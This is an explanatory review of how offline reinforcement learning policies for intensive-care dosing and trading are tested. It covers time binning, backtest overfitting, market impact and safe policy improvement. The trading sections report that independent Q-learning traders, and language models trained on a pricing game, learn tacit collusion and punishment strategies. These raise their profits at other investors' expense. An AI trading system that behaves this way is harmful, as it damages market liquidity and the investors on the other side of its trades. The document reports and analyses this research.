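Most offline studies sort irregular records into equal time intervals before training, a step called *binning*. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 such studies in health care and found that 43 had resampled their data in this way. Their own experiments show that it can reverse cause and effect. (Vaidya also wrote The Bottom Line's review of OVISS, with help from Frost, so the two critiques are not independent.)

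Suppose a nurse finds a patient's glucose at 13 mmol/L at 10:20 and raises the insulin rate at 10:34. If researchers average glucose and insulin over each hour, such as 10:00 to 11:00, a reading taken after a dose in another patient's records can look like the reason for that dose. The recommended remedy is to pair each hour's treatment with the previous hour's readings. But for the first patient, this makes the increase in insulin look like a response to the normal glucose before 10:00 and the reading of 13 look like its result, so a learner would see insulin raising blood sugar.

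Frost and colleagues looked for these reversals in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. The records came from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the public database used in many sepsis studies. They found 39,342 cases where staff raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading and 2,049 where they lowered or stopped it after a low one. In more than 70% of these cases, the reading and the rate change fell within a single interval and so appeared in the wrong order.

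The high figure makes sense because nurses responded quickly, with a median delay of 14 minutes after a high reading. Two events 14 minutes apart have a 77% chance of falling in the same one-hour interval and a 94% chance of falling in the same four-hour interval. Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low glucose, since readings of 3 and 9 average to a healthy 6.

To measure the effect on policies, the team needed to observe how patients would respond to any dose, so they used the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. The FDA accepts the simulator as a substitute for animal studies before human trials of an artificial pancreas. The team's 30 virtual patients differed in characteristics such as insulin sensitivity and how fast their stomachs emptied.

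A reasonably competent policy, standing in for a clinician, treated the virtual patients and generated the records. It could change the insulin rate only at irregular times, from 10 minutes to two hours apart. Frost and colleagues then trained three offline algorithms, including conservative Q-learning, on either the original records or resampled versions. They tested the learned policies on virtual patients not used in training.

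Policies that learned from records grouped into fixed time intervals received up to 60% less reward than those that learned from the original timings. With four-hour intervals, the usual choice in sepsis research, every policy did worse than the simulated clinician.

Fitted Q-evaluation did not reveal this problem. On binned records, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, because it learned from the same scrambled sequences as the policies. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on the original records, so the binning caused the errors, not the evaluation method. A hospital with only binned records would have seen promising results and no sign of the problem.

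The 60% figure shouldn't be applied to sepsis, because the simulator set decision times at random, whereas nurses check more often when they are worried. The simulator's readings are also simple, which may make lost detail more harmful. The team tested only methods that learn without building a model of the patient.

Sepsis researchers have begun to examine timing. Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo studied the effects of misaligned readings and treatments in *Off by a beat* (2026). In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours using the same training procedure. One- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results with one of their two methods for learning a policy, but the pattern changed with the other method.

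Shorter steps can represent time more faithfully, but they also leave importance sampling with far fewer patients for judging the policy. Seventy-two hours of treatment contain 18 four-hour decisions but 72 hourly ones. Even if clinicians had a 90% chance of matching the policy each hour, only about five patients in 10,000 would receive treatment that matched it throughout.

### From one hospital to another

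Results from several hospitals are more convincing than results from one, but they can all share the same error. If doctors everywhere reserve vasopressin for patients who look worse than their charts suggest, every dataset will contain the same confounding. A more familiar problem is that results may not hold at other hospitals. GLUCOSE's estimated advantage over clinicians, for example, shrank by more than two thirds on patients from other hospitals.

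In the OVISS data, clinicians gave vasopressin to nearly half the patients in the Boston dataset and about a quarter of those at the University of Pittsburgh's hospitals. The learned policy recommended it for 87% of patients in both places.

Some of the differences probably come from the records rather than the patients. According to Kalimouttou and colleagues, 57% of the Pittsburgh patients were on a ventilator when shock began, but under 1% of those in Boston were. Intensive care units in two American cities are unlikely to differ that much, so the databases may define or store the information differently. Ventilation is one of the policy's inputs, so the software could receive different data for the same patient in each city.

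A hospital could first test the policy on its own records, but it might have too few to estimate its effect precisely. In the Californian test group of 628 patients, the estimated advantage over clinicians was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129. One of the outside datasets had 910 patients from 208 hospitals, or about four per hospital.

Even a small hospital can inspect what the policy recommends without estimating survival. In a paper for a conference of the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), Hangqi Ren and Junyi Liao describe an audit of how recommendations change with a patient's condition. One sepsis model fit the records well statistically but recommended lower vasopressor doses as lactate rose, contrary to resuscitation guidelines. A doctor could spot that error from a few dozen test cases.

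## What can backtests and simulators show about a trading policy?

A *backtest* runs a trading policy through past market data and adds up its profits and losses. Price histories show what almost any small trade would have earned, because a small trade would hardly have changed the price, whereas hospital records don't show how a patient would have fared on a different dose. A researcher can backtest a thousand policies at no risk to anyone, but with that many attempts, it is easy to mistake a lucky policy for a good one.

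### The best of a thousand tries

Traders often judge a policy by its *Sharpe ratio*, the return above the risk-free interest rate divided by the volatility (standard deviation) of returns. An annual ratio estimated from T years of data has a standard error of about 1/√T, so after one year a policy with no skill will usually have a ratio between −1 and 1. But the researcher reports the best policy, whose ratio will be higher than a typical policy's.

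| Skill-less policies tried | Expected best ratio, 1 year of data | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 0.72 |

The figures assume that the policies' results are independent and roughly normally distributed. With 1,000 attempts and five years of prices, chance alone produces a best ratio of 1.45, and most investors would be very happy with a true ratio that high.

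A reinforcement learning team can easily reach 1,000 attempts by trying every combination of ten reward settings, ten network designs and ten random seeds. GLUCOSE's developers also picked the best of 200 models by its score on a test set, but they could check it on patients from other hospitals. A trading firm can hold back its most recent data for a final test, but only the first test on that data is independent. If the policy fails and the team adjusts it, the held-back data has influenced the choice of policy.

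The *deflated Sharpe ratio*, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado introduced in 2014, corrects for the search. It compares the winner with the best score expected from luck:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4)]

SR is the winning policy's Sharpe ratio per period, T is the number of periods, and SR₀ is the highest ratio expected among policies with no skill. The term g₃ measures the skewness of the returns, and g₄ measures how often extreme returns occur. Φ converts the result into a probability. A probability of 0.95 means that a policy whose true ratio was only SR₀ would score this well 5% of the time.

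Suppose the best of 1,000 policies has an annual ratio of 2 over five years of daily data. Its deflated ratio is about 0.89, below the usual 0.95 standard. If the team had tried only ten policies, the deflated ratio would be above 0.99. The deflated ratio also depends on the shape of the returns. A policy that sells options, for example, might earn small, steady gains and occasionally take a large loss, so its returns could have a g₃ of −3 and a g₄ of 30. With the same annual ratio and 1,000 tries, its deflated ratio would be about 0.84.

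The correction depends on an accurate count of attempts. Policies that differ only in their random seed may trade almost identically, so 1,000 runs may amount to far fewer independent attempts, and estimating that number takes judgement. Abandoned experiments also count, although nobody outside the firm may know about them. The deflated ratio corrects only for luck, so it doesn't account for a trading cost that the backtest leaves out.

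### Prices that do not react

The largest cost missing from a backtest is often market impact. Recorded prices stay the same no matter how many shares the policy sells. Pippas and colleagues found that reinforcement learning studies often assume that the investor cannot move the market, that trading costs are fixed and that every order goes through, although some studies do model these costs.

A common rule of thumb puts the price move at

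move = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

where σ is the daily volatility, Q the size of the order, V the day's trading volume and Y a coefficient often close to 1. With Y at 1 and volatility at 2%, selling 10% of a day's volume moves the price by about 0.63%. If the price falls along the same curve while the order fills, the average share sells for about 0.42% less than the starting price.

Suppose a backtest shows a gain of 0.3% per trade before impact. An order for 0.1% of daily volume would lose about 0.04% to impact, leaving most of the gain. An order for 10% of daily volume would lose more than the whole gain. The backtest gives the same percentage return for both, so the fund can't use it to determine how much money the policy can manage.

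The price impact of a policy's own trades has to be included in the reward during training. Subtracting an estimated cost afterwards makes the reported profit more realistic but doesn't change the policy. A policy trained on prices that never react to its trades gains nothing by splitting up an order, so it will learn to sell everything at the most favourable moment, which is what execution algorithms are designed to avoid.

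The coefficient is also uncertain, and an order can have a much larger impact in a crisis. If volatility tripled and volume halved, the order that moved the price by 0.63% would move it by about 2.7%. A firm can estimate impact from its own past orders, but traders tend to sell fastest when they expect the price to fall anyway, so the records combine the effect of the orders with price falls that might have happened without them. The same problem arises in medicine when a drug is given mostly to the sickest patients. Randomly assigning orders, as AHL did in its futures experiment, avoids it.

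It is also hard to tell from trading records whether a policy's limit order would have been filled. The record may show that 3,000 shares traded at 50.00, but whether the policy's order would have been among them depends on its place in the queue. A backtest that assumes the order was filled will overstate the profits of a market maker, whose income depends on such orders. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan, 2025), a review of 167 articles, found the most consistent improvements in market making, so this possible bias matters when interpreting its results.

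### Markets that change

A policy can pass a fair test with realistic costs and still fail when the market changes. Hoque and colleagues list new regulations, new technology and changes in other traders' behaviour among the causes.

Suppose a policy buys after every sharp fall and sells when the price recovers. In a calm period it makes 1% on each of 20 trades, for a total gain of 22%. Then one fall continues, and the policy loses 25% before it sells. A backtest of this same policy shows the 22% gain if it ends before that fall and a loss of 8.5% if it ends after it.

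Testing across a crisis is therefore much more informative than testing on a random sample of days, provided that training stops before the crisis begins. Chen, Cheng and colleagues trained an options market maker on data ending in 2017 and tested it over a period that included the crash of March 2020, when the S&P 500 completed a fall of about a third in under five weeks. The market maker improved on delta hedging by 3.1% on average, but it did better than delta hedging in falling markets and worse in rising ones.

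The split is more useful than the average because it shows which market moves the policy was positioned for. The policy would probably have looked good in a test that stopped in late March 2020, and like a mistake in one that began with the recovery in April. March 2020 was also a single event, and the next crisis may start in a different market. Anyone who designs a policy today already knows how the 2020 crisis went.

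Firms can retrain a policy regularly to keep up with changes in the market. For high-frequency trading, Pippas and colleagues describe a proposal to collect data during the day under a preset exploration plan and update the algorithm after the market closes. But training only on recent data leaves a smaller sample. Cutting the sample from five years to one raises the standard error of a Sharpe ratio from 0.45 to 1, so a firm that adapts faster also has more trouble telling whether it has adapted to a real pattern or to noise.

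### Learning to hold back

Some of the change comes from competitors that are also learning. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), an economics working paper, simulates a market where two Q-learning traders know what an asset is worth before everyone else does. They submit orders alongside *noise traders*, who buy or sell at random. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and sets the price. Another group of investors trades on price alone, buying when the asset looks cheap relative to its long-run average.

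If the informed traders buy a lot of an undervalued asset, they push up the price and reduce their own profit. Competing traders buy more than would maximize their combined profit, because each bears only part of the cost of the higher price. A cartel would trade less. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that in a similar market with two traders, a cartel's orders are about a quarter smaller than those of competing traders and its profits are one eighth higher.

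The algorithms in Dou and colleagues' simulations could not communicate, and each maximised only its own profit. In each of 1,000 sessions, they traded until neither had changed its strategy for a million periods. When there was little random trading and many investors traded on price alone, the algorithms' profits ended up about 75% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, and about 10% higher than if they had competed.

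The researchers then forced one algorithm to trade more aggressively for a single period, and it gained at the other's expense. In the next period, both traded aggressively and lost money. After a weaker repeat, they returned to trading less aggressively. Economists call this a *price-trigger strategy* because a large price move triggers the punishment. When the researchers removed the previous price from the algorithms' inputs, the extra profit disappeared.

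Neither algorithm reasons about punishment. Dou and colleagues explain the pattern as a product of ordinary Q-learning:

1. Early on, both algorithms mostly act at random, and aggressive trading earns the most against a random opponent.
2. As they explore less, both trade aggressively against each other. Their profits fall, and so do their estimates for aggressive trading.
3. Occasional exploration shows that trading cautiously pays better after a period in which the price moved only moderately.
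4. When both trade cautiously, the price moves moderately again, which reinforces the habit. After a large price move, aggressive trading still has the higher estimate, so both return to it for a while.

With a lot of random trading, the algorithms can infer too little about each other from the price for this to work. They still earned more than they would have by competing, but for a different reason. Suppose aggressive trading is really worth 10 and cautious trading 9. A few unlucky losses lower an algorithm's estimate for aggressive trading to 6. It then stops trading aggressively, and since Q-learning updates only the action taken, the estimate stays at 6 apart from rare experiments. If lucky gains raised the estimate to 14 instead, the algorithm would keep trading aggressively and the results would bring the estimate back down. So only underestimates last, and they are more common for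 aggressive orders because random trading affects those orders more. Dou and colleagues call this *over-pruning*. They nickname it "artificial stupidity" and the earlier mechanism "artificial intelligence".

In both cases the market became less liquid and prices became less informative about what assets were worth. In the low-noise simulation, each algorithm earned about 54 per period, almost all of it from the investors who traded on price alone. If that is 10% above the competitive level, only about 5 of the 54 came from holding back, and the rest came from knowing the asset's value.

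### Objections to the result

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that the Wharton paper uses the word "collusion", which normally means a secret agreement, while reporting that there was no agreement. The objection is partly about wording, but the wording matters legally because antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent. Two algorithms that separately learn to trade less aggressively may therefore not violate current law.

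A stricter definition ignores intent and counts behavior as collusion only if traders punish anyone who stops cooperating. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, apply it to algorithms that set product prices and argue that high prices alone may just result from faulty learning. They cite work in which Q-learners punished a rival for raising its price as well as for cutting it, although a cartel has little reason to discourage a rival from charging more.

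To test directly for punishment, Tran and Yu copy a running market, force one trader to deviate in the copy, and use the same random numbers in both versions, so any later difference comes from the deviation. Their Q-learning traders closed 86% of the gap between competitive and cartel trading, yet the rival never reacted and the deviation was profitable. The cause was over-pruning, which disappeared when they used *counterfactual updates*, which also revise the estimates for actions the algorithm did not take. With much less noise, the rival responded, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable.

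This is consistent with the punishment that Dou and colleagues found. Tran and Yu's market has no investors who trade on price alone, and Dou and colleagues also found only over-pruning where such investors were scarce. But it narrows the claim, because enforced collusion needs quiet markets and a particular mix of investors. Over-pruning is a defect in a learning method, and a competent firm would want to fix it because the firm is passing up profit.

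The amount of training is a more practical concern. The sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one decision per second during New York trading hours, the shortest would take over three years and the longest about 8,500. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop on AI in finance, doubts that traders would train for so long or have enough observations, given how often circumstances change. Firms can avoid this problem by training in simulated markets, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do, but each algorithm then learns against simulated rivals instead of the ones it will meet.

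A newer study needed much less experience. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, trained ten pairs of algorithms to sell shares, with about 400,000 decisions for each algorithm. Both members of a pair start with 100 shares at a price of 10 and have ten steps to sell them. If they sell V shares between them in one step, both receive the current price minus 0.002V, and the price then stays lower by 0.001V. These numbers are enough to work out what some simple plans would cost each seller, compared with selling everything at 10:

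| Plan | First seller's cost | Second seller's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both sell 10 shares at every step | 13 | 13 |
| First sells 20 a step for five steps, second sells 10 a step | 12 | 15.5 |
| Both sell 20 a step for five steps | 16 | 16 |

The two algorithms do best as a pair when both sell steadily, but either can gain by selling faster while the other sells steadily. Each could see the price but not the other's orders. In all ten pairs, both algorithms ended with lower costs than competing sellers would have, though not as low as if both had sold steadily. When the researchers forced one to begin with a larger sale, the other sold faster over the next four steps. This wiped out the first algorithm's gain in every pair, at almost no cost to the other.

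However, the price was an unusually clear signal because Koulouris and Campajola removed nearly all other price movements. Selling ten extra shares lowers the next price by 0.01. If the ten steps covered a day with ordinary volatility of 2%, unrelated movements would change the price by about 0.06 at each step, and the algorithm would have difficulty detecting the extra sale.

It is unknown whether anything similar happens on real exchanges. Goldstein (2026) says in slides for a European Central Bank forum that a lack of data limits empirical research on the question.

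### Why separate limits do not help

Pre-trade controls set upper limits on what a trader can do. An algorithm that has learned to hold back sends smaller orders, so it stays further below these limits than a competitive algorithm would. A constrained Markov decision process for each algorithm wouldn't help either if its cost measured the risk to the firm running the algorithm, because the harm falls on other investors.

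A minimum order size would be a strange remedy, since trading less is often sensible. A regulator could instead restrict what the algorithms remember. Removing the previous price from their memory ended the punishment in the simulations, but Dou and colleagues warn that limits on memory or complexity can make over-pruning worse. Competition helps more reliably, and in their simulations the extra profit shrank as the number of informed traders rose from four to nine.

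To detect the behaviour, someone would have to study the algorithms together, for example by running Tran and Yu's test with several firms' policies in one simulated market. But testing rules such as RTS 6 apply to one firm at a time, and firms guard their policies closely.

Algorithms may also learn to trade too much together. In follow-up simulations described by Goldstein, algorithms that plan ahead bought aggressively in tandem, created a bubble, and then sold in a coordinated way that resembled a crash. Position limits would make each trader's part smaller, but the total can still be large. By the square-root rule, a firm that sells 1% of daily volume expects to move the price by 0.2%. If ten firms do so on the same day, the price moves by about 0.63%, which their separate backtests would not have shown.

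### What market simulators reproduce

A simulator can supply the reactions that a backtest lacks, in more or less detail.

| Type | How the market responds to an order | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | It doesn't | Market impact and changes in behaviour |
| Impact formula | The price moves by a set amount | Queues, and orders that others would cancel or add |
| Simulated order book | The order uses up offers and changes the flow of later orders | Traders who change their strategy |
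| Several learning traders | Rivals adapt to the policy | Rivals unlike those in the simulation |

Developers usually check a simulator by comparing its prices with real ones. A good simulator reproduces well-known patterns, such as clusters of volatile days and more frequent extreme price moves than a normal distribution would give. One with an interactive order book also reproduces the basic mechanics of how a policy's own orders move the price.

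A simulated market can match these patterns and still respond incorrectly to a new policy. Tran and Yu give an example from a product-pricing game, in which they trained small language models by reinforcement learning against different rivals. One model faced a rival that copied its last price, and learned to keep its price high. Another faced a rival that kept undercutting it, and in some runs learned to match the cuts. When each model played against a copy of itself, both pairs settled on nearly the same high prices. But after a forced 10% price cut, the model trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut in full, while the other did not respond. Someone who calibrated a simulator only to the settled prices could not tell which kind of trader to put in it.

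The same experiment shows how much a policy depends on the rivals it trains against. A model trained only against copies of itself learned to charge its cost plus half a unit, whatever its rival did. It kept the same markup when the researchers multiplied all prices by ten, although the best markup should also have been ten times larger. Changing the units can thus expose a flaw in a strategy that otherwise looks sound. Such tests take few resources and don't require a realistic market, because the right answer is known in advance.

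Comparing a simulator's responses to orders with the real market's is a better test than comparing prices. A firm can place real orders at random times, measure how the price and the order book react, and check whether the simulator reacts in the same way. This test works for orders of ordinary size in ordinary conditions, but it can't show how lenders would treat a fund in trouble or how many market makers would withdraw in a panic. Unlike a simulator of diabetes patients, a market simulator also has to model competitors, and the test can't show what a competitor would do after spotting a pattern in the firm's trades.

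### Hedging and order execution

Backtests and simulators are most convincing for tasks that don't require the policy to predict where prices will go, such as hedging an option. Learning to hedge requires many examples of how prices might move, and a simulator can produce a million 40-day price paths. The 22 years of training data for the options market maker contain fewer than 140 that don't overlap. The contract also fixes what the option pays at each final price, a small hedger has little effect on the market, and delta hedging provides a solid benchmark. The simulated prices still have to be realistic, since the options policy did worse after training in artificial markets than after training on real data.

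Order execution is the easiest kind of trading policy to test. Each order finishes within minutes or hours, its cost is known the same day, and a busy firm places hundreds of them. Market impact is still a problem for the backtest, but the firm can measure it, and can compare two algorithms by randomly assigning live orders to them. Suppose costs have a standard deviation of 0.5% across orders and the new algorithm saves 0.01%. The firm would need about 80,000 orders for an 80% chance of detecting the saving at the 5% significance level, which takes around nine months at 400 orders a day. With the same power and significance level, it would take about 31 years to show that an investment policy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has any skill.

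## How much data would a statistical guarantee take?

Showing that a harm is rare takes a large sample, even if the harm never happens in that sample. If a dosing policy has a risk p of causing severe hypoglycaemia in each patient, the chance of treating n patients without a case is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after treating n patients without a case, a hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the risk is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

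| Claim, with 95% confidence | Cases needed, all without harm | Hospital with 500 suitable patients a year | Trading desk, one case a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 300 | 7 months | 1.2 years |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 years | 12 years |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60 years | 119 years |

If one case results in harm, the requirement in the middle row rises to about 4,700 cases. A policy whose true risk is within the limit can also fail. If its true risk is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without harm. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true risk below about 1 in 28,000.

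The cases have to be independent. Three thousand hourly insulin doses may come from only 125 patients in their first day of treatment. If the risk depends mostly on the patient, those doses provide little more evidence than 125 independent cases would.

The policy and its environment also have to stay the same while the data is collected. Markets are unlikely to stay the same for 12 years, and few firms would leave a policy unchanged for that long. A firm that retrains its policy every month gets about 21 trading days of data from each version, which is enough to show, at best, that large losses happen on fewer than one day in seven.

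### A lower bound from old records

The rule of three counts only cases that the policy itself handled, and a new policy has none. *High-confidence policy improvement* uses records of the current policy instead. It estimates the new policy's average return, subtracts a margin for error, and compares the result with the current policy:

adopt π_new if V_low(π_new) > V(π_current), otherwise keep π_current

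*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies this rule to a self-driving car. A candidate that passes becomes the current policy, and the next candidate has to beat it.

The size of the margin decides whether the rule is usable. If returns lie between 0 and 1, such as death and survival, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

V_low = V̂ − b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

where V̂ is the estimate, n the number of patients, δ the permitted chance of error and b the largest weight that any patient can have. When the new policy treats the patients itself, every weight is 1, and about 600 patients give a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence. With importance sampling, which reweights old patients according to how well their treatment matched the new policy, the weights multiply at every decision. If clinicians choose the recommended treatment half the time, each decision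 doubles the largest weight.

| Decisions per patient | Largest weight | Patients needed for a five-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 4 | 9,600 |
| 5 | 32 | 610,000 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 41 trillion |

The last row has as many decisions as a patient's record in the AI Clinician study. Bounds that account for how much the weights vary in practice need less data. But *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites a proof that the data required by methods based on importance sampling grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Guaranteeing improvement with high confidence is therefore realistic for one or two decisions, but not for three days of intensive care unless the new policy stays very close to what clinicians already do.

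### Seldonian algorithms

The rule above protects only the average return. A policy could pass by improving glucose control overall while causing more hypoglycaemia. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a framework in which the user defines the harm separately. They call the resulting algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Such an algorithm has to satisfy

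Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns, and g is positive if that policy is unacceptable, for example because it causes more hypoglycaemia than the current one. The probability is over the data, not the patients. If 100 hospitals each ran the algorithm on their own records with δ at 5%, we should expect at most about five to receive an unacceptable policy. A patient on an acceptable policy can still have hypoglycaemia, because g compares averages.

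The usual design has three steps:

1. Split the records into two parts.
2. Use the first part to pick the policy that looks best and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Test that one policy on the second part. If the test shows with enough confidence that g is at most zero, return the policy. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The split matters because a policy chosen for its good results on some records will look better on those records than it is. Suppose the chosen policy seems to reduce time with low glucose by 0.3 hours a day, and the daily estimates have a standard deviation of two hours. With 400 days in the second part, the lower bound is 0.14 hours and the policy passes. With 100 days, the bound is −0.03 hours, so the algorithm returns no solution, although the estimated benefit is the same.

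A user may also ask for something impossible, or for near certainty from a few weeks of data. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a page introducing the framework, explains that an algorithm required to be certain could never act.

### The diabetes experiment

Thomas and his co-authors tried the framework on a bolus calculator, which tells a person with type 1 diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal:

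dose = (glucose − target)/CF + carbohydrate/CR

The target blood glucose was 108 mg/dL. CF and CR are personal settings: CF is how strongly insulin lowers that person's glucose, and CR is how much carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers. The algorithm had to improve both settings for a virtual adult who ate three meals a day, at random times and of random sizes. The measure of harm penalized low blood sugar, and penalized dangerous readings especially heavily.

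The researchers repeated the experiment 200 times. A standard algorithm, which returned the policy with the best estimate, often increased low blood sugar even though its reward function penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did, though trials in which it kept the old settings also count as safe. It found safe improvements with one to five months of data. An earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), reported three to six months. By the rule of three, 200 trials without a failure put the failure rate for that virtual patient below about 1.5%.

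A few months of data were enough because the problem was tiny. The calculator had only two settings, which stayed fixed throughout each day, so each day needed one weight instead of a product of several. The settings also varied at random from day to day. If CR had varied evenly between 8 and 12, for example, a quarter of the days would have used values between 10 and 11, and the average outcome on those days would be a direct estimate for that range. Hospital records rarely contain such variation, and creating it means experimenting on patients, though within limits that a doctor can set.

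This experiment also used unsplit data. It tested a short list of candidates on the same days and made each test stricter to compensate. The tests were t-tests, which assume that averages roughly follow a normal distribution, so the 95% guarantee was approximate. Thomas and his co-authors call such methods *quasi-Seldonian*, and chose one because strict versions often need far more data. They did not intend the calculator for clinical use, and Stanford News' *Stanford, UMass Amherst develop algorithms that train AI to avoid specific misbehaviors* reported that the group was not ready to test it on people.

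### Copying current practice where data are thin

A Seldonian algorithm accepts or rejects a whole policy. *Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB), a method from Laroche and his co-authors, instead treats each action in each state separately. It counts how often the action appears in the records for that state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes that action exactly as often as the current policy does. The new policy assigns the remaining probability to the best of the well-recorded actions.

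With a threshold of 100 cases, a group of 1,000 similar patients might give this result:

| Insulin dose | Recorded cases | Clinicians' share | Estimated value | New policy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 500 | 50% | 0.2 | 0% |
| 2 units | 300 | 30% | 0.4 | 95% |
| 4 units | 150 | 15% | 0.3 | 0% |
| 6 units | 50 | 5% | 0.9 | 5% |

Ordinary Q-learning would give everyone six units on the strength of 50 cases. SPIBB leaves that dose at 5%.

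The clinicians presumably had reasons for giving those 50 patients six units. If the records don't include those reasons, the new policy would copy only the share, giving six units to a random 5%. Handing such cases back to a clinician would be closer to the method's purpose.

The researchers tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 squares, where a learner had to reach the opposite corner but sometimes moved in an unintended direction. They generated 100,000 datasets and looked at the worst 1% of results. On average, ordinary learning improved on the current policy, but it fairly often produced a disastrous one, even from large datasets, because some actions appeared only once or twice in the data. SPIBB did at least as well as the current policy in almost every setting.

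The theory asks for much more data than these tests used. For a policy to lose at most ζ with probability 1 − δ, every state and action would need a count of at least

N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2SA × 2^S / δ)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, V the largest possible return and γ the discount factor. For the 25-square grid, with four actions, a discount factor of 0.95, a tolerated loss of 0.1 and 95% confidence, N is about 8 million. The experiments used thresholds of roughly 5 to 20. With 750 groups of patients and 25 treatments, N would be about 170 million for each treatment in each group. SPIBB is designed to work when some counts fall short, but its own error bound contains the same terms, so at a threshold of 20 the evidence for its safety comes from the experiments and not from the theorem.

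*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) attributes the bound's looseness partly to the number of states and actions. Its method removes that number from the bound by restricting which decisions the new policy may change. The bound still depends on the discount factor, so long episodes still require a lot of data.

### Safety between check-ups

All these methods assess a patient at set times, but lactate or blood pressure can cross a limit between two readings. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, June 2026) lets the policy choose both the treatment and the time of the next check. It requires the patient to stay within the limit throughout, with probability at least 1 − α, and allows at most K checks.

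Their solution is to demand a safety margin at each check, large enough to cover whatever might happen before the next one:

g(x) + L[(e^(λτ) − 1)b/λ + ce^(λτ)W] ≤ 0

The function g is negative on the safe side of the limit, and τ is the time until the next check. The patient's condition drifts at rate b, and deviations grow at rate λ. W bounds the random disturbances, c measures how sensitive the patient is to them, and L converts all this into the units of g.

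If the lactate limit is 8.5 mmol/L, a patient at 6.0 has a margin of 2.5. Suppose b is 0.2 per hour, λ is 0.1 per hour, c and L are both 1, and W is 0.5 for every four hours. The next check can then be after four hours, which requires a margin of 1.7, but not after eight, which requires 4.7.

In each interval, the patient may lack the required margin, or the disturbance may exceed W. If each of these failures has a probability of at most α/(2K), the total risk over K intervals is at most α. With eight intervals and a total risk of 5%, each failure can have a probability of at most 1 in 320 per interval.

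Further theorems extend the result to policies learned from records. If the constraint holds in the reweighted data by a small margin, the policy satisfies the real constraint with high probability. In its general form, the theorem gives no figure for how many patients this requires, because the number depends on how well researchers can estimate the weights. It also assumes that the records cover all the relevant treatments and that each check reveals the patient's full condition.

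Wang and colleagues say the margin in the formula is generally impossible to compute directly, so they derive one that researchers can estimate from recorded changes in patients. But adjusting that margin to the patient and the interval made training unstable, so the experiments used a single constant instead. The theorem's guarantee then holds only if the constant is large enough for every condition the patient can reach.

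The researchers also ran the test in a simulator built around one representative sepsis patient, and did not try learning from records alone. They combined constrained policy optimisation with both kinds of timing. All 500 simulated runs were safe when the policy chose when to check, and 0.6% were safe when checks came at equal intervals. However, they measured safety only after a critical time, 20 hours in the charts, whereas the theorem covers the whole treatment. The lactate limit was also lenient. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that doctors consider anything above 2 mmol/L abnormal and associate levels above 4 with much higher mortality.

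### Heavy tails

A correct theorem provides no guarantee when its assumptions are false. For trading policies, the most dangerous assumption is often that extreme losses are not much larger than the losses in the data.

A policy that makes about $1,000 on an ordinary day and loses $5 million on one day in 2,000 would lose about $1,500 a day on average. It would have a 68% chance of going three years without the large loss, and a t-test on those three years would then show a reliable profit with high confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would avoid this error if the assumed range of outcomes included a $5 million loss. It would then give a valid lower bound of about −$222,000 a day, which is too loose to be useful.

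Wang and colleagues' theorem has three versions that show what heavy tails cost. If the disturbance between two checks has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the bound W for a risk of 1 in 320 depends on what else the designer knows:

| Known about the disturbance | Bound W |
|---|---|
| Only the mean | 320 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 25 |
| Tails no heavier than a normal distribution's | 4.4 |

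A margin based on 320 would rule out almost any treatment, while one based on 4.4 is practical but wrong if a few patients react far more strongly than the rest.

### Hidden causes, new patients and reused data

Collecting more data does not remove confounding. In the earlier example of patients in shock, ignoring severity gave an estimate of 66% instead of the correct 75%. With 100 treated patients, the 95% interval around that estimate is just wide enough to include 75%, but with 100,000 it runs from 65.7% to 66.3%. The diabetes experiment avoids this problem by varying the settings randomly each day, so nothing about the patient influences which settings apply.

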